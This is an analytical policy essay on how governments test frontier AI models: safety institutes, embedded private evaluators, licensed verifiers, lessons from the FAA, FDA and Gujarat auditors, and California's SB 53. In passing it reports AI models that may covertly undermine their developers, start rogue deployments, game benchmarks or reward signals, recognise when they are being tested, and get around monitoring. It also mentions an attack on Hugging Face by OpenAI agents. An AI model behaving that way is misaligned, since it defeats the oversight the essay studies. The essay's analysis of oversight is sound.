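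Qiao and colleagues used only public information, so a country with good but secret arrangements would look unprepared. Their contributors include people from Alibaba Cloud, Baidu and Huawei, as well as from universities and safety groups abroad. The company contributors bring inside knowledge of Chinese firms but may bias the report in those firms' favour. Even so, the finding about evaluation fits the rest of the evidence, since setting up an office is much easier than staffing a laboratory.

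### Ten languages and two models

Governments can also share the work of testing AI systems. Ten members, including Britain, the United States, the EU, Japan and Kenya, formed a network of AI safety institutes in November 2024. It is now called the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science.

In one of its joint tests, Singapore's institute led participants from eight other members in checking whether safeguards work in languages other than English. They tested two open-weight models in ten languages, including Cantonese, Farsi, Kiswahili, Malay and Telugu. They translated more than 6,000 prompts covering privacy, violent and non-violent crime, intellectual property and attempts to get around the safeguards. Another language model and human speakers of the languages both graded the answers.

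The safeguards' strength varied with the language and the type of harm, and so did the reliability of the automatic grader, which sometimes disagreed with the human graders. This matters for a law that relies on automated tests, because a model could appear equally safe in every language only because the grader was worse at some of them.

The test was too small to rank the languages precisely. If the prompts were spread evenly, each combination of language and harm had about 120 prompts, so a measured refusal rate of 90% would have a margin of error of about five percentage points. Still, no single institute could easily have done the work, since few have staff who speak both Telugu and Kiswahili.

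### What smaller institutes contribute, and what borrowing costs

Singapore's role suggests how a small institute can be useful without AISI's budget, by specialising in something the large ones neglect. Japan's institute has published guides to evaluating AI systems and to red-teaming them (deliberately attacking them to find weaknesses). Canada gave its institute C$50 million over five years and has academics do much of the research. India has spread its institute's work across universities and other partners instead of building a central laboratory. South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since January 2026, gives the country's institute a statutory basis, which neither AISI nor CAISSI has.

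A country can often reasonably rely on other countries' findings for the rest. A model that can break into a simulated network in London can also do it in Ottawa, so there is little point in every country paying to repeat the test.

But a country that relies on others' findings doesn't choose the questions. AISI's remit leaves out discrimination, for example, and a foreign institute won't usually know which software a small country's hospitals run. The findings can also stop without warning, as CAISSI's did. A Canadian or Kenyan committee would have even less chance than Congress of finding out why, since it cannot summon American officials.

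The ability to tell whether a finding is right is the hardest thing for a government to borrow from abroad. A foreign government that wanted to act on CAISI's evaluation of DeepSeek would need people who could judge which comparisons were fair and preferably rerun a few. If a cyber test of AISI's size costs at most about $87,500, Canada's institute could afford to repeat several on its budget of C$10 million a year, as long as the model was open or its developer agreed.

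## Should a state build expertise, buy it or require companies to supply it?

A government that wants to know what a new model can do has four ways to find out. It can run its own laboratory, as Britain does. It can rely on outside evaluators under contract to either the state or the developer. It can license private verifiers and make every developer hire one. Or it can order developers to disclose the facts. Governments can combine these, as the EU AI Office does with its testers, contractors and power to demand documents.

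| Test | State laboratory | Contracted evaluators | Licensed verifiers | Mandatory disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Access | By agreement, unless a statute compels it | By agreement, sometimes deeper than a government gets | Whatever the licensing law makes developers grant | None to the model, only to the facts the law lists |
| Independence | From companies fairly good, from ministers often poor | Depends on who pays and who can end the contract | Poor if developers pick the verifier, better if the state does | None, since the company writes the evidence |
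| Cost to the state | High: £66 million a year for AISI | Moderate, or nothing if the developer pays | Low to moderate, for supervising the verifiers | Low to collect, higher to read properly |
| Speed | Slow to staff, then quick | Weeks to months | Slow to set up, then quick | As quick as the legal deadline |
| Freedom to publish | Up to ministers, unless a statute protects it | Up to the contract | Up to the licence | Up to the law, which may keep reports secret |
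| Power to compel | None without a statute | None | Indirect: the verifier can refuse a certificate | Strong, for the listed facts |

A disclosure law can force an unwilling company to provide facts, but it doesn't supply the state with staff who can tell whether those facts are right. A laboratory has such staff but can't compel companies to disclose anything. A state that could afford only two of the four options should probably choose these, and keep the laboratory small. The main argument against this choice is that private evaluators obtained access in the autumn of 2026 that governments had been asking for.

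### Evaluators with desks inside the companies

In September 2026 Dario Amodei proposed that every frontier developer give outside evaluators ongoing, "employee-like" access, and committed Anthropic to doing so. Sam Altman promised the same for OpenAI.

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that a METR team had started work. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), the six evaluators have company equipment and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessors. METR publishes its findings, and Anthropic can't veto them. Anthropic can require redactions within categories fixed in advance, but it decides which passages fall into them. EconoTimes mentions no right to delay publication.

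Anthropic made heavy use of the power to classify material in METR's assessment of its AI research, published three weeks later. But METR included a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, so readers know roughly what is missing. The table was difficult to produce because some redactions are hard to describe without revealing what they hide.

OpenAI announced its own programme on 16 November, in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. It has four assessors, each with a narrower job:

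- Apollo Research is sending six people for four months to find out whether models could covertly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI's safeguards would detect it.
- METR will look for bad behaviour in OpenAI's largest run so far of reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward). It also has a preliminary agreement to test the company's monitoring again.
- Transluce has six weeks on site to judge how well OpenAI's own tests pick up deception, manipulation and reward hacking, which means scoring well without doing the task as intended. It describes the job in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*.
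- Goodfire will examine the inside of models during training, mainly for the benefit of OpenAI's researchers.

OpenAI and each assessor agree on the scope of the assessment. METR, for example, sets its own priorities, but only within the selected training run and the agreed access. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Apollo's terms on publication. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including the evidence behind a conclusion, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can explain how the redactions affect its conclusions. It can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally attests to the information or Apollo establishes it some other way. If OpenAI declines to attest, Apollo can disclose the refusal.

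OpenAI can also request delays. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company's September principles for assessors included time to fix problems before publication. A delay is sensible for a security flaw that attackers could use, but harder to justify for a finding that bears on a bill due for a vote next month.

AI safety researchers told NPR that the programme falls far short of what OpenAI had promised (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). Mowshowitz agrees that it doesn't give employee-level access, but welcomes the choice of assessors and thinks Goodfire's part looks a lot like contract work. The narrower scope does seem a real loss, because an assessor who can explore the company's systems freely may notice a problem that nobody thought to include in a list of four questions.

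### What evaluators and governments can each do

Private evaluators have had more access to the companies than most governments. In September Anthropic reportedly refused AISI access to new models twice within a month, and in October it gave METR desks. Early in 2026 METR had examined the most capable internal models of Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, including their raw reasoning, for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. METR concluded that AI agents at these companies could plausibly start a small "rogue deployment", meaning agents that run without anyone's knowledge or permission. It also concluded that they could not have hidden a large one from an active investigation. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) argues that assessing a whole company at intervals is more promising than assessing one model at its launch. That seems right, because companies use their best models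 internally for months before release.

These tests can change what companies do. In its list of updates, METR says that one of its staff and a researcher from Redwood Research spent three weeks attacking the system OpenAI uses to monitor its own agents. They found several ways around it and learned that OpenAI was not monitoring reinforcement learning runs when the testing began. OpenAI now monitors those runs for all its strongest models.

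Evaluators can also talk to legislators without asking a minister. METR's president, Chris Painter, gave written testimony to the US Senate in September.

A private evaluator has to leave when the company tells it to. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) argues that METR is not, because it has too few staff for the job and no authority that Anthropic can't revoke. METR also has close social ties to the industry, of a kind that might require an accountant to withdraw from an audit. By its own account, it works from a shared research centre that hosts some AI company staff.

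Gyges goes too far, because METR has published findings unfavorable to Anthropic. In May, METR (2026) found that one of Anthropic's risk reports did not adequately support its conclusion about AI research. In November, METR agreed that the risk from the company's July models was low, but thought they might already have crossed an early warning threshold (*Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, 2026). Gyges is right about revocation, though. Anthropic has compared its evaluators to the examiners who work inside large banks, but a bank doesn't have the power to remove its examiners.

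A government can make its testing body permanent by statute and apply one rule to every developer, including those that would never invite METR to test their models. It can also use secret information in its tests. A test for whether a model helps with biological weapons is better if the testers know what past weapons programmes found difficult, and few governments would share that knowledge with a nonprofit like METR. METR had two security incidents in 2026, in which attackers stole a key for public models and later probed its systems, though it believes they got nothing sensitive.

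### Who chooses the verifier?

*Regulatory Markets for AI Safety* (2019), by Jack Clark and Gillian Hadfield, proposed giving private testers some legal force. The legislature sets an outcome, such as a maximum rate of some harmful failure. A public agency licenses private verifiers that can show their methods achieve it, and every developer must hire one. The agency then audits the verifiers and withdraws the licences of those that perform badly. The state would need to know whether verifiers do their job, but it could let them invent new tests, and they could pay market salaries. The American draft bill of June 2026, which would have CAISSI certify private auditors, closely resembles this proposal.

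Developers may shop for a lenient verifier. Unusually good evidence on this risk comes from the Indian state of Gujarat, where factories had to hire and pay private auditors to measure their pollution. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan, 2013) describes a two-year experiment with 473 plants there. Under the ordinary system, auditors tended to report emissions just below the legal limit when the true figure was higher. For a randomly chosen group of plants, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central pool and had someone else repeat some of the measurements. Auditors in that group were about 80% less likely to falsely report a plant as compliant, and the plants cut their pollution.

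AI developers currently use something closer to the old Gujarat system. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*, reports that Anthropic will pay the consultancy Accenture to test its models and safeguards from inside the company. Each firm expects to invest at least $1 billion over five years, which for Anthropic would average at least $200 million a year, more than twice AISI's budget. Accenture is also the largest user of Anthropic's coding product. The arrangement looks awkward because Anthropic's own criteria say that evaluators should not hold equity in a company or depend on it financially. Anthropic acknowledges this and says that pooled or government funding would be better, but that neither exists yet. It aims to propose by 15 December how governments could support such evaluators.

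Random assignment would be harder in AI than in Gujarat. A verifier with hundreds of factories to visit can risk annoying one, but an AI verifier with five possible customers may not survive losing two. Two people who measure emissions from the same chimney should also get about the same answer, but Irene Solaiman of Hugging Face points out that AI evaluators use inconsistent methods, which makes their results difficult to compare. Results also depend on the software around a model, since good tools can make a weaker model outperform a stronger one.

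Someone also had to repeat the measurements in Gujarat. A state that licenses AI verifiers needs its own testers to repeat the verifiers' measurements, so it still needs a public laboratory, though licensing can make that laboratory smaller.

### When Boeing's employees worked for the regulator

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has never had enough engineers to check every part of every aircraft, so it lets manufacturers' employees approve some of the work on its behalf. The manufacturer pays these employees, but they are supposed to represent the FAA. By the time of the 737 MAX, an FAA office of fewer than 50 people oversaw about 1,500 such employees at Boeing.

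Two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed, in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. In both cases the flight-control software MCAS, acting on a faulty reading from one sensor, repeatedly pushed the nose down. Late in development, Boeing had increased the amount MCAS could move the tail surface at a time from 0.6 to 2.5 degrees, and key FAA officials didn't know.

The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure investigated for 18 months, and its majority staff published the final report in September 2020. It blamed Boeing's engineering assumptions and secrecy, and "grossly insufficient oversight" by the FAA. Several of its findings concern delegation directly:

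- In 2012 a Boeing test pilot in a simulator took more than ten seconds to respond when MCAS activated wrongly, and judged the result catastrophic. Boeing employees with delegated authority knew about the test, and the FAA did not hear of it.
- In 2013 Boeing staff worried that calling MCAS a new function would bring more certification work and pilot training. A delegated employee agreed to describe it to outsiders as part of an existing function.
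- In a 2016 Boeing survey, 39% of the delegated employees who answered said they had felt undue pressure.
- FAA managers had sometimes overruled their own specialists after Boeing objected.

Congress kept delegation but tightened it. Under a law of December 2020, the FAA must approve the individual employees who act for it.

AI regulation shares the conditions that led to this. The company's staff understand the product best, the regulator has far fewer people, and a late change can make a dangerous part of the system much more powerful after the regulator has stopped reviewing it. A developer that certified its own model would have Boeing's conflict of interest. The last finding also suggests that expert civil servants are not enough, because the FAA's specialists had done their job.

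The analogy is weaker for outside evaluators. METR's staff aren't paid by Anthropic and can criticise it in public, which Boeing's delegated employees could hardly do. In other respects AI is a worse candidate for delegation than aircraft. Aviation had decades of agreed standards, so a delegated engineer mostly checked a design against a rule, while an AI tester often has to decide what the rule should be. An air crash is also public, whereas outsiders may never learn of an AI failure inside a company. And the FAA could ground the aircraft once it decided to act, but AISI has no equivalent power over AI systems.

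### Drug fees and model credits

Since 1992 American drug companies have paid the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to review their products. In fiscal 2025 the fee for an application with clinical data was about $4.3 million. Fees cover roughly two-thirds of the agency's spending on human drugs.

The FDA used the fees to hire more staff, which sped up approvals. GAO found that the median approval time for standard new drugs fell from 27 months in 1993 to 14 months in 2001. In return for the fees, the FDA accepted target dates for its decisions, which it renegotiates with the industry every five years. These deadlines may have made approvals less safe. *Drug-Review Deadlines and Safety Problems* (Carpenter, Zucker and Avorn, 2008) found that drugs approved just before a deadline were more likely to have serious safety problems later, although FDA staff disputed the data.

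Britain's new AI Biosecurity Lab also has industry support, but none of it is cash, as Stan (2026) points out in *UK funds £100m AI biosecurity lab with OpenAI and Anthropic*. The Cabinet Office's *Introducing the AI Biosecurity Lab* (2026) promises £100 million of public money. OpenAI is to add £100 million in computing, model credits and access to its best relevant models, and Anthropic up to £100 million in credits, access and technical support. The companies could supply two-thirds of the total, about the same share as the drug industry's.

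The FDA collects a fee by statute from every company that applies for drug approval. It can spend that fee on a reviewer who rejects the company's drug, and the company can't ask for a refund because it dislikes the decision. Model credits, by contrast, are voluntary donations from two companies. They buy only the donor's models and probably cost the donor less than their face value. If either company stopped donating, the lab would have to rebuild part of its work on another company's product.

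The conflict is mild for this lab, because its job is to detect outbreaks and speed up vaccines and treatments, and it won't license its donors. But it will help inform the regulation of AI-designed medicines, and scientists who have built their tools on two companies' models have some reason to favour rules that keep those models available. The same deal would be much more worrying at AISI. If ministers want AI companies to pay for their own oversight, a compulsory levy would be safer. A levy of 0.1% on the sales of three hypothetical developers, each selling £22 billion a year, could fund all of AISI.

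### Pay, and people who change sides

A state that funds a laboratory may still struggle to staff it, because AI companies pay much more. The ordinary American civil-service scale ends just under $200,000 a year, and the top salary AISI advertised in 2025 was £145,000, or about $190,000. Anthropic commonly advertised research engineer jobs that year at more than $300,000, excluding shares. The Wall Street Journal reported in December 2025 that OpenAI's stock awards averaged about $1.5 million per employee, roughly eight times the top of AISI's range. AISI's entire budget would cover awards of that size for fewer than 60 people.

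A few enormous awards raise an average like that a lot, and AISI has still hired more than 100 technical staff. Some people will take a large pay cut to work on a problem they think matters, at least for a few years. The CAISSI bill caps pay for its specially appointed experts at the vice president's official salary, which is a little under $300,000. That would help with recruitment, but it would be far below a senior offer from a developer.

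Experts move between government, AI companies and nonprofits. Paul Christiano worked at OpenAI, founded the nonprofit from which METR later split off, and became head of AI safety at the US AI Safety Institute in 2024. According to the campaign page *OpenAI Report Card*, he joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation, which controls the company, in September 2026. Elizabeth Kelly, the institute's first director, went to Anthropic in 2025.

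Staff who move between regulators and industry spread knowledge as well as sympathy, and studies of other regulators disagree about which effect is stronger. *The Revolving Door and the SEC's Enforcement Outcomes* (DeHaan, Kedia, Koh and Rajgopal, 2015) followed 336 lawyers at the US securities regulator. With some qualifications, its results fit the idea that lawyers who hope to move to a private job enforce harder, because a tough record shows their skill. *From Revolving Doors to Regulatory Capture?* (Tabakovic and Wollmann, 2018) found that American patent examiners granted more patents to the firms that later hired them.

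AI testers are probably more like the patent examiners than the financial lawyers. Their most likely next employers are the four or five companies whose models they test, whereas a financial lawyer can join any of hundreds of law firms, few of which were ever the target of a case. Banning all such moves would make recruitment even harder, but a public laboratory could keep staff off tests of a former employer for a year or two and require them to report job offers. OpenAI's protocols for its embedded assessors already cover conflicts of interest and cooling-off periods.

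### Is checking easier than building?

Sceptics of public laboratories say the state will always lag behind companies, which have more researchers, more computers and the newest models. They argue that by the time officials understand one system, its successor is on sale.

The usual reply is that an auditor can find errors in a company's accounts without being able to run the company. Checking a claim generally takes less work than producing it. METR found Anthropic's February argument inadequate without having to train Claude, and AISI's short cyber tests cost a tiny fraction of what a frontier model costs. This is particularly true of claims that something is possible, since one clear failure is enough to show that a safeguard fails.

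The reply is much weaker when a developer claims that a model will *not* do something. Suppose testers make *n* independent attempts to provoke a dangerous action and see none. The highest failure rate *p* that is still consistent with this result at 95% confidence satisfies

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ 3 / n.

After 10,000 attempts without a failure, the true failure rate could still be as high as three in 10,000. At that rate, a product that handled 10 million similar requests a day would fail 3,000 times a day. To bring the upper limit down to one in a million, testers would need three million attempts without a failure. If each attempt used the 2.5 million tokens that AISI usually allows for a short cyber task, at a hypothetical $5 per million tokens, testing one claim about one model could cost $37.5 million, over 40% of AISI's yearly budget.

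Even this calculation is too optimistic, because it assumes that a model behaves the same way in tests as in use. GPT-6.2 Astra usually recognised when it was being tested, and running more attempts does not correct for that.

Checking also fails when there is nothing definite to check. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, worries that people are talking about "verifying" and "auditing" before the science can support it. Companies don't make structured claims about loss of control that an outsider could cleanly confirm or refute, and nobody has settled methods for measuring whether a model might try to undermine human control. A good score on an alignment benchmark may mean only that training taught the model to game the benchmark. An auditor then has to do original research, so the state's shortage of researchers and computers matters again.

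A legislature can make developers' claims easier to check by specifying what form the evidence must take as well as what it must cover. It could require a developer to state in advance what result would count against its claim, and to hand over the test scripts and the full records of each attempt. A public team of a few dozen people could do useful work with that material, whereas even a team of several hundred would have to start from scratch if the developer only declared the model safe in a ten-page summary.

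## Does public research lead to law, and to better law?

A public team can check developers' claims very well and still have no effect on legislation. To be a good basis for law, its work has to reach lawmakers, change what they enact, and lead to laws that work better than the ones they would have passed without it.

Showing that research reached a legislature, that it changed a law, and that the new law works better each requires different evidence. A quotation in a committee report can show that research reached a legislature, as it does for OTA's polygraph study. Showing that research changed a law requires stronger evidence, such as a draft that changed after a study came out, or an experiment that randomly chooses which officials see the findings. Showing that the new law works better requires counts of harm from before and after it, and from places without it. The evidence for seat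 belts comes close to that standard. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer et al., 2025) cites a federal estimate that seat belts have saved over 8,900 American lives a year for four decades. No AI statute has comparable evidence.

### An experiment with 1,818 mayors

The best evidence that research can change what governments do comes from Brazil. In *How Research Affects Policy*, Hjort, Moreira and colleagues (2021) worked with an association of municipalities that holds a convention for newly elected mayors. From the 1,818 mayors due to attend in 2016, they chose 881 at random and invited them to a 45-minute session on reminder letters to taxpayers. A presenter described trials in which such letters had persuaded more people to pay their taxes, and handed out a short brief. The other 937 were not invited to the session.

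Between 15 and 24 months later, interviewers who did not know which mayors had received an invitation phoned the town halls. Only 37.9% of the invited mayors had gone to the session, so simply comparing invited with uninvited towns would understate the effect of going. The researchers corrected for this with the ratio

effect of attending = (difference in use of letters) / (difference in attendance),

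where both differences are between invited and uninvited towns. Attending raised the use of reminders by 10.3 percentage points, from 31.7% in the uninvited group. Working backwards, the invitation alone raised it by about four points. The standard error was 5.3 points, which gives a 95% confidence interval from just below zero to about 21. The effect is probably real, but it could be small.

Hjort and colleagues also ran an experiment on beliefs, with 764 officials from 579 municipalities. They offered each official the result of a study on early-childhood programmes in exchange for tickets in a lottery for a trip to the United States. On average, the officials gave up tickets worth about $36. Most then moved their estimates towards the study's result, though about a quarter didn't change theirs.

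The officials trusted larger studies more, but by less than they should have. If a perfectly rational reader gives a study weight π and earlier beliefs weight 1 − π, then π / (1 − π) should rise in proportion to the number of participants. One American study was 37.9 times as large as another, but the officials' ratio for it was only 5.4 times as high. The researchers couldn't tell whether officials trusted the small study too much or the large one too little. Either mistake would matter in AI, where a committee may have to weigh one striking demonstration against many dull results.

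### Cities that ignored their own trials

American cities have been slower to act on research, even their own. *Bottlenecks for Evidence Adoption* (DellaVigna, Kim and Linos, 2023) followed up 73 trials that 30 cities ran between 2015 and 2019 with the Behavioural Insights Team, which applies psychology to public services. In a typical trial, a city tested whether a simpler letter got more people to pay an overdue fine. The researchers later asked every department whether it had kept using any of the new versions.

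The cities had adopted the tested changes in 20 of 73 cases, or 27%. The strength of the results made little difference. Cities adopted 30% of the changes that had a clear positive effect and 25% of those that had seemed to make things worse. Whether the city already sent that kind of letter mattered far more. Cities adopted the new wording in 14 of 21 cases (67%) when they already sent such a letter, but in only 6 of 52 (12%) when the trial had introduced a new one. Academics and the unit's own staff had expected a gap of 11 percentage points, but the actual gap was 55.

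DellaVigna and colleagues attribute this mainly to inertia. An existing letter has a budget and somebody whose job is to send it, while a new one needs a decision every time. When asked what would help them adopt successful changes, city employees ranked priority from their leaders near the top and stronger evidence near the bottom. The cities got about a third of the improvement they could have had.

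A national AI law is much harder to adopt than a reminder letter. A Brazilian mayor acting alone can order the letters, they cost little, and nobody lobbies against them. An AI bill needs a majority, and some of the world's richest companies may oppose it. The mayors also had evidence that a policy works, whereas most public research on AI shows that a model can do something dangerous, not whether a particular rule would help. Hjort and colleagues add that a recommendation with no research behind it might have persuaded the mayors just as well.

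The finding about inertia probably applies best to AI. Research should get into law more easily where a bill, an agency or a yearly review is already in place, as a bill was in California.

### From SB 1047 to SB 53

In 2024 California's legislature passed SB 1047, a bill by State Senator Scott Wiener on the largest AI models. *SB 53* (2025), the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis of a later bill, describes what SB 1047 would have done. Developers would have needed safety protocols before training began, a way to shut the model down, and an outside auditor. The bill would have banned them from releasing a model that was too dangerous. Penalties could have reached 10% of the cost of the computing used to train the model, or 30% for a repeat offence. A new state board would have updated the definitions.

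Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill that September. He objected that it covered only the largest and most expensive models, when smaller ones might be just as dangerous, and that it ignored how people used the models. He wrote that a law for California alone might be justified but had to be "based on empirical evidence and science", and that the state could not wait for a catastrophe. He then asked three academics and policy experts, Fei-Fei Li, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar and Jennifer Tour Chayes, to lead a report.

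The report came out on 17 June 2025 and endorsed no particular bill. Wiener had already introduced SB 53 in January. It first dealt mainly with whistleblowers and a public computing cluster, and the Senate passed that version by 37 votes to 0. In July, about three weeks after the report, Wiener added duties on transparency and incident reporting. The Senate approved the final text by 29 votes to 8 on 13 September, according to LegiScan's *CA SB53* (2025), and Newsom signed it on 29 September, exactly a year after his veto. The evidence of influence is stronger here than for the polygraph study, because the bill changed soon after the experts reported and in the direction they had advised.

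| What the experts advised | What SB 53 requires | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Publish information on safety, security and testing | Large developers publish a safety framework, and a summary of risk assessments with each new model | Any set standard for the assessments |
| Publish where training data comes from and how widely people use models | No such duty | Both, though another state law covers some training data |
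| Encourage independent evaluation and protect outside researchers from legal threats | Large developers describe how far they used outside evaluators | A duty to use one, and the legal protection |
| Protect whistleblowers, possibly including contractors and reports of dangers that break no law | Protection for safety staff who report a catastrophic danger or a breach of the act | Contractors and most other employees |
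| Collect incident reports, compulsory for developers and voluntary for users | Developers report within 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent danger to life; the public may report too | Most near misses |
| Set thresholds that suit the purpose and can change | A threshold of 10²⁶ operations, with yearly advice from the Department of Technology | Any power to change it without a new law |

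The legislature also borrowed the experts' wording. One of the report's principles lists whistleblower protections, third-party evaluations and public-facing information sharing as key instruments of transparency. The legislature's findings, in AGORA's copy of the statute, repeat that sentence almost word for word but omit "third-party evaluations".

### What the evidence explains and what politics explains

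That omission fits the rest of the bill's history. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection lists changes that Wiener made to meet opponents' concerns, and none of them followed from a new finding about AI. He dropped independent audits, which would have begun in 2030, and cut the maximum fine from $10 million to $1 million. He also removed contractors from the whistleblower protections and let developers withhold risk assessments of internally used models from the public.

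The evidence does even less to explain the law's scope. Newsom had objected that an earlier bill covered only the biggest models, yet SB 53 kept the same computing threshold and applied its strictest duties only to companies with over $500 million in yearly revenue. The experts had cautioned in their report against thresholds based on a company's size, because a small company can build a powerful model. The California Chamber of Commerce and two technology industry groups quoted that passage to argue for amendments. Anthropic, which supported the bill, cited the same report's principle of "trust but verify".

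Evidence of danger also grew between the veto and the signature. Bommasani and colleagues record that in April 2025 OpenAI thought its models were close to giving novices meaningful help with known biological threats. In May Anthropic added safeguards to a new model because it could not rule out that they were needed. Still, the law Newsom signed was much lighter than the bill he had vetoed.

Disclosure may be the right response to uncertain evidence, and the experts may have recommended it for that reason, but this doesn't explain the cuts to audits and fines. Timing may also have mattered. GovTech's *As Regulation Ban Looms, California Issues Frontier AI Study* notes that Congress was then considering a ten-year ban on state regulation of AI, which gave supporters of a state law a reason to accept a modest one quickly.

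New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025, apparently without commissioning a report of its own. The bill also required safety frameworks, and incident reports within 72 hours, with fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. So a legislature could arrive at similar clauses, and stricter ones, without an expert group like California's. The comparison is rough, though, because a draft of the California report had been public since March and both states could draw on SB 1047.

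The report probably helped to determine what kind of law California would have, and gave a governor who had vetoed one bill a respectable reason to sign another. Politics then seems to have determined how strong the law would be. The law also looks a lot like the American cities' letters. Anthropic told legislators that the bill would formalise practices that it and many other developers already followed, and a developer can meet the reporting duty through the system card it already publishes. Independent audits, which would have been new, were dropped from the bill.

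### Has SB 53 worked?

SB 53 is the first state statute aimed specifically at frontier AI, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*, and Newsom presented it as a blueprint for other states. Its requirements took effect in January 2026. Nobody has yet shown that it has reduced any harm, and some of its clauses will make it hard to find out whether it has.

The law counts four kinds of event as a critical safety incident. Three of them require a death, an injury or catastrophic harm, which the law defines as more than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or over $1 billion in damage. The fourth is a model deceiving its developer to get around controls in a way that materially raises the risk of catastrophe, outside a test designed to provoke such deception. The July attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents, the most instructive AI incident of the year, injured nobody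 as far as is known. Unless it caused over $1 billion in damage, OpenAI would have had to report it only if it fitted the fourth definition, and a lawyer could argue that either way.

The law may also not cover some of the models it was written for, since most of Anthropic's 2026 models used less computing than the law's threshold. From January 2027, the Department of Technology must advise the legislature every year on whether to update the definitions. The Office of Emergency Services must publish its first yearly summary of incidents around then. The summary will be anonymous and aggregated, so it may show how many incidents developers reported but not which developers reported them.

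### How much evidence should a legislature wait for?

Newsom's demand for evidence is part of a wider dispute. Bommasani and 19 co-authors, including the three leaders of the California group, argued in the journal *Science* in 2025 for policy that is based on evidence and also produces it. The California report applies this approach. Bommasani and colleagues count as evidence not only harm that has already happened but also historical comparisons, simulations and attacks by testers. They point out that nobody has to see a nuclear weapon explode to predict that it would do great damage. Where evidence is thin, they want laws that add to it through disclosure, access for outside researchers and incident reports.

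Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, worry that if legislators set the standard of proof too high, they will neglect risks that are hard to study before they occur. A strict standard also favours the industry, which gains from each year without rules and holds much of the missing evidence. The call for evidence-based policy appeals to people with money at stake, and the works they cite include an article by the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz called *Base AI policy on evidence, not existential angst*.

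Their precedent is tobacco. In January 1954 American cigarette companies announced in hundreds of newspapers that they would pay for research into smoking and health, and for decades they maintained that the question was still open. Public research still helped to bring about a law, though, as in California, the industry helped to weaken it. The US Surgeon General, the government's chief public-health doctor, published a report on smoking in 1964, and about 18 months later Congress required a warning on every packet. The wording was mild, and the act stopped states from requiring a stronger warning.

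Bommasani and colleagues also use the example of tobacco, but draw a different lesson. They argue that because cigarette companies knew more about the danger than they admitted, a law should make companies disclose their own findings. They add that they are not accusing AI companies of the same motives. The comparison is also weaker for AI because several developers have published alarming results about their own models, and because perhaps no one has the answer on the most serious risks.

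The two camps disagree less than their papers' titles suggest, since Casper and colleagues also want the first AI rules to make risks easier to find and study. *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy* (2025), which cites both, proposes that a large machine-learning conference build agreement among scientists. The two camps still disagree about how much proof a legislature needs for stronger measures, such as forbidding a release.

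A simple calculation shows why one standard of proof can't suit every rule. Let *p* be the probability that a danger is real, *H* the yearly harm that a rule would prevent if it is, after subtracting the rule's costs, and *C* the yearly cost of the rule if the danger turns out not to exist. Suppose another year of research would settle the question. Waiting then costs *pH* on average and acting now costs (1 − *p*)*C*, so acting now is better if

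p > C / (C + H).

If a danger would do $1 billion of net harm a year, a reporting duty that costs $10 million is worth imposing when the danger is more than about 1% likely to be real. If banning a model's release would cost $1 billion, the probability must be above 50% to justify the ban. A legislator can therefore consistently support SB 53 on weak evidence and want much stronger evidence for SB 1047.

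In real cases, a year of research rarely settles anything, and a legislature may find a bad rule hard to repeal, which raises *C*. But a legislator who asks for "more evidence" should be able to say which of these numbers it would change and who will collect it. If only the company can collect it and no law requires the company to share it, the legislator may not get it for a very long time.

### Research first or law first?

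Governments have tried both orders, so their records offer a rough test.

| Government | Public research body | Law on frontier models |
|---|---|---|
| Britain | AISI, since 2023 | None |
| United States (federal) | CAISSI, founded in 2023 as the US AI Safety Institute | None |
| European Union | AI Office, since 2024 | AI Act, passed in 2024 |
| California | No laboratory, but an expert group in 2024–25 | SB 53, passed in 2025 |
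| South Korea | AI Safety Institute, since 2024 | AI Basic Act, in force since January 2026 |

Of the five cases, Britain and the United States have the oldest institutes and are the only two without a statute. Research may be replacing law, because a minister with a respected laboratory can point to it when someone asks for legislation. Or governments that already preferred voluntary agreements may have had more reason to build institutes that work by agreement. Five cases are too few to separate these explanations, especially as Britain and the United States also have the closest ties to the leading developers.

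Britain's record counts against the idea that lawmakers are only waiting for proof. The prime minister publicly accepted the danger after AISI's letter, yet his government did not promise a statute on frontier AI. The American city employees might recognise this, since they thought priority from their leaders would help more than better evidence. It fits Casper and colleagues' argument less well, because Britain's delay seems to result more from access, relations with Washington and competing priorities than from an impossible standard of proof.

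The EU's experience shows that a legislature can pass a law before it has a laboratory, and that regulators can then use the law to gather evidence. The AI Office's demands for information about the July incidents are the kind of evidence-producing policy that Bommasani and colleagues recommend. Acting early also had drawbacks, including a computing threshold that is already becoming outdated and delays to many of the rules on high-risk uses.

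The seemingly more systematic comparisons published in 2026 do not measure whether public research leads to law or to better law. Prabhakar and colleagues score official documents from seven countries and the EU on how fully they address AI's risks and whether institutions are ready to carry them out. They state that their scores estimate neither enforcement nor results, so a government could score well with excellent rules that nobody enforces. Their information stops at 15 August 2026, nine days before the AI Office sent its first formal requests.

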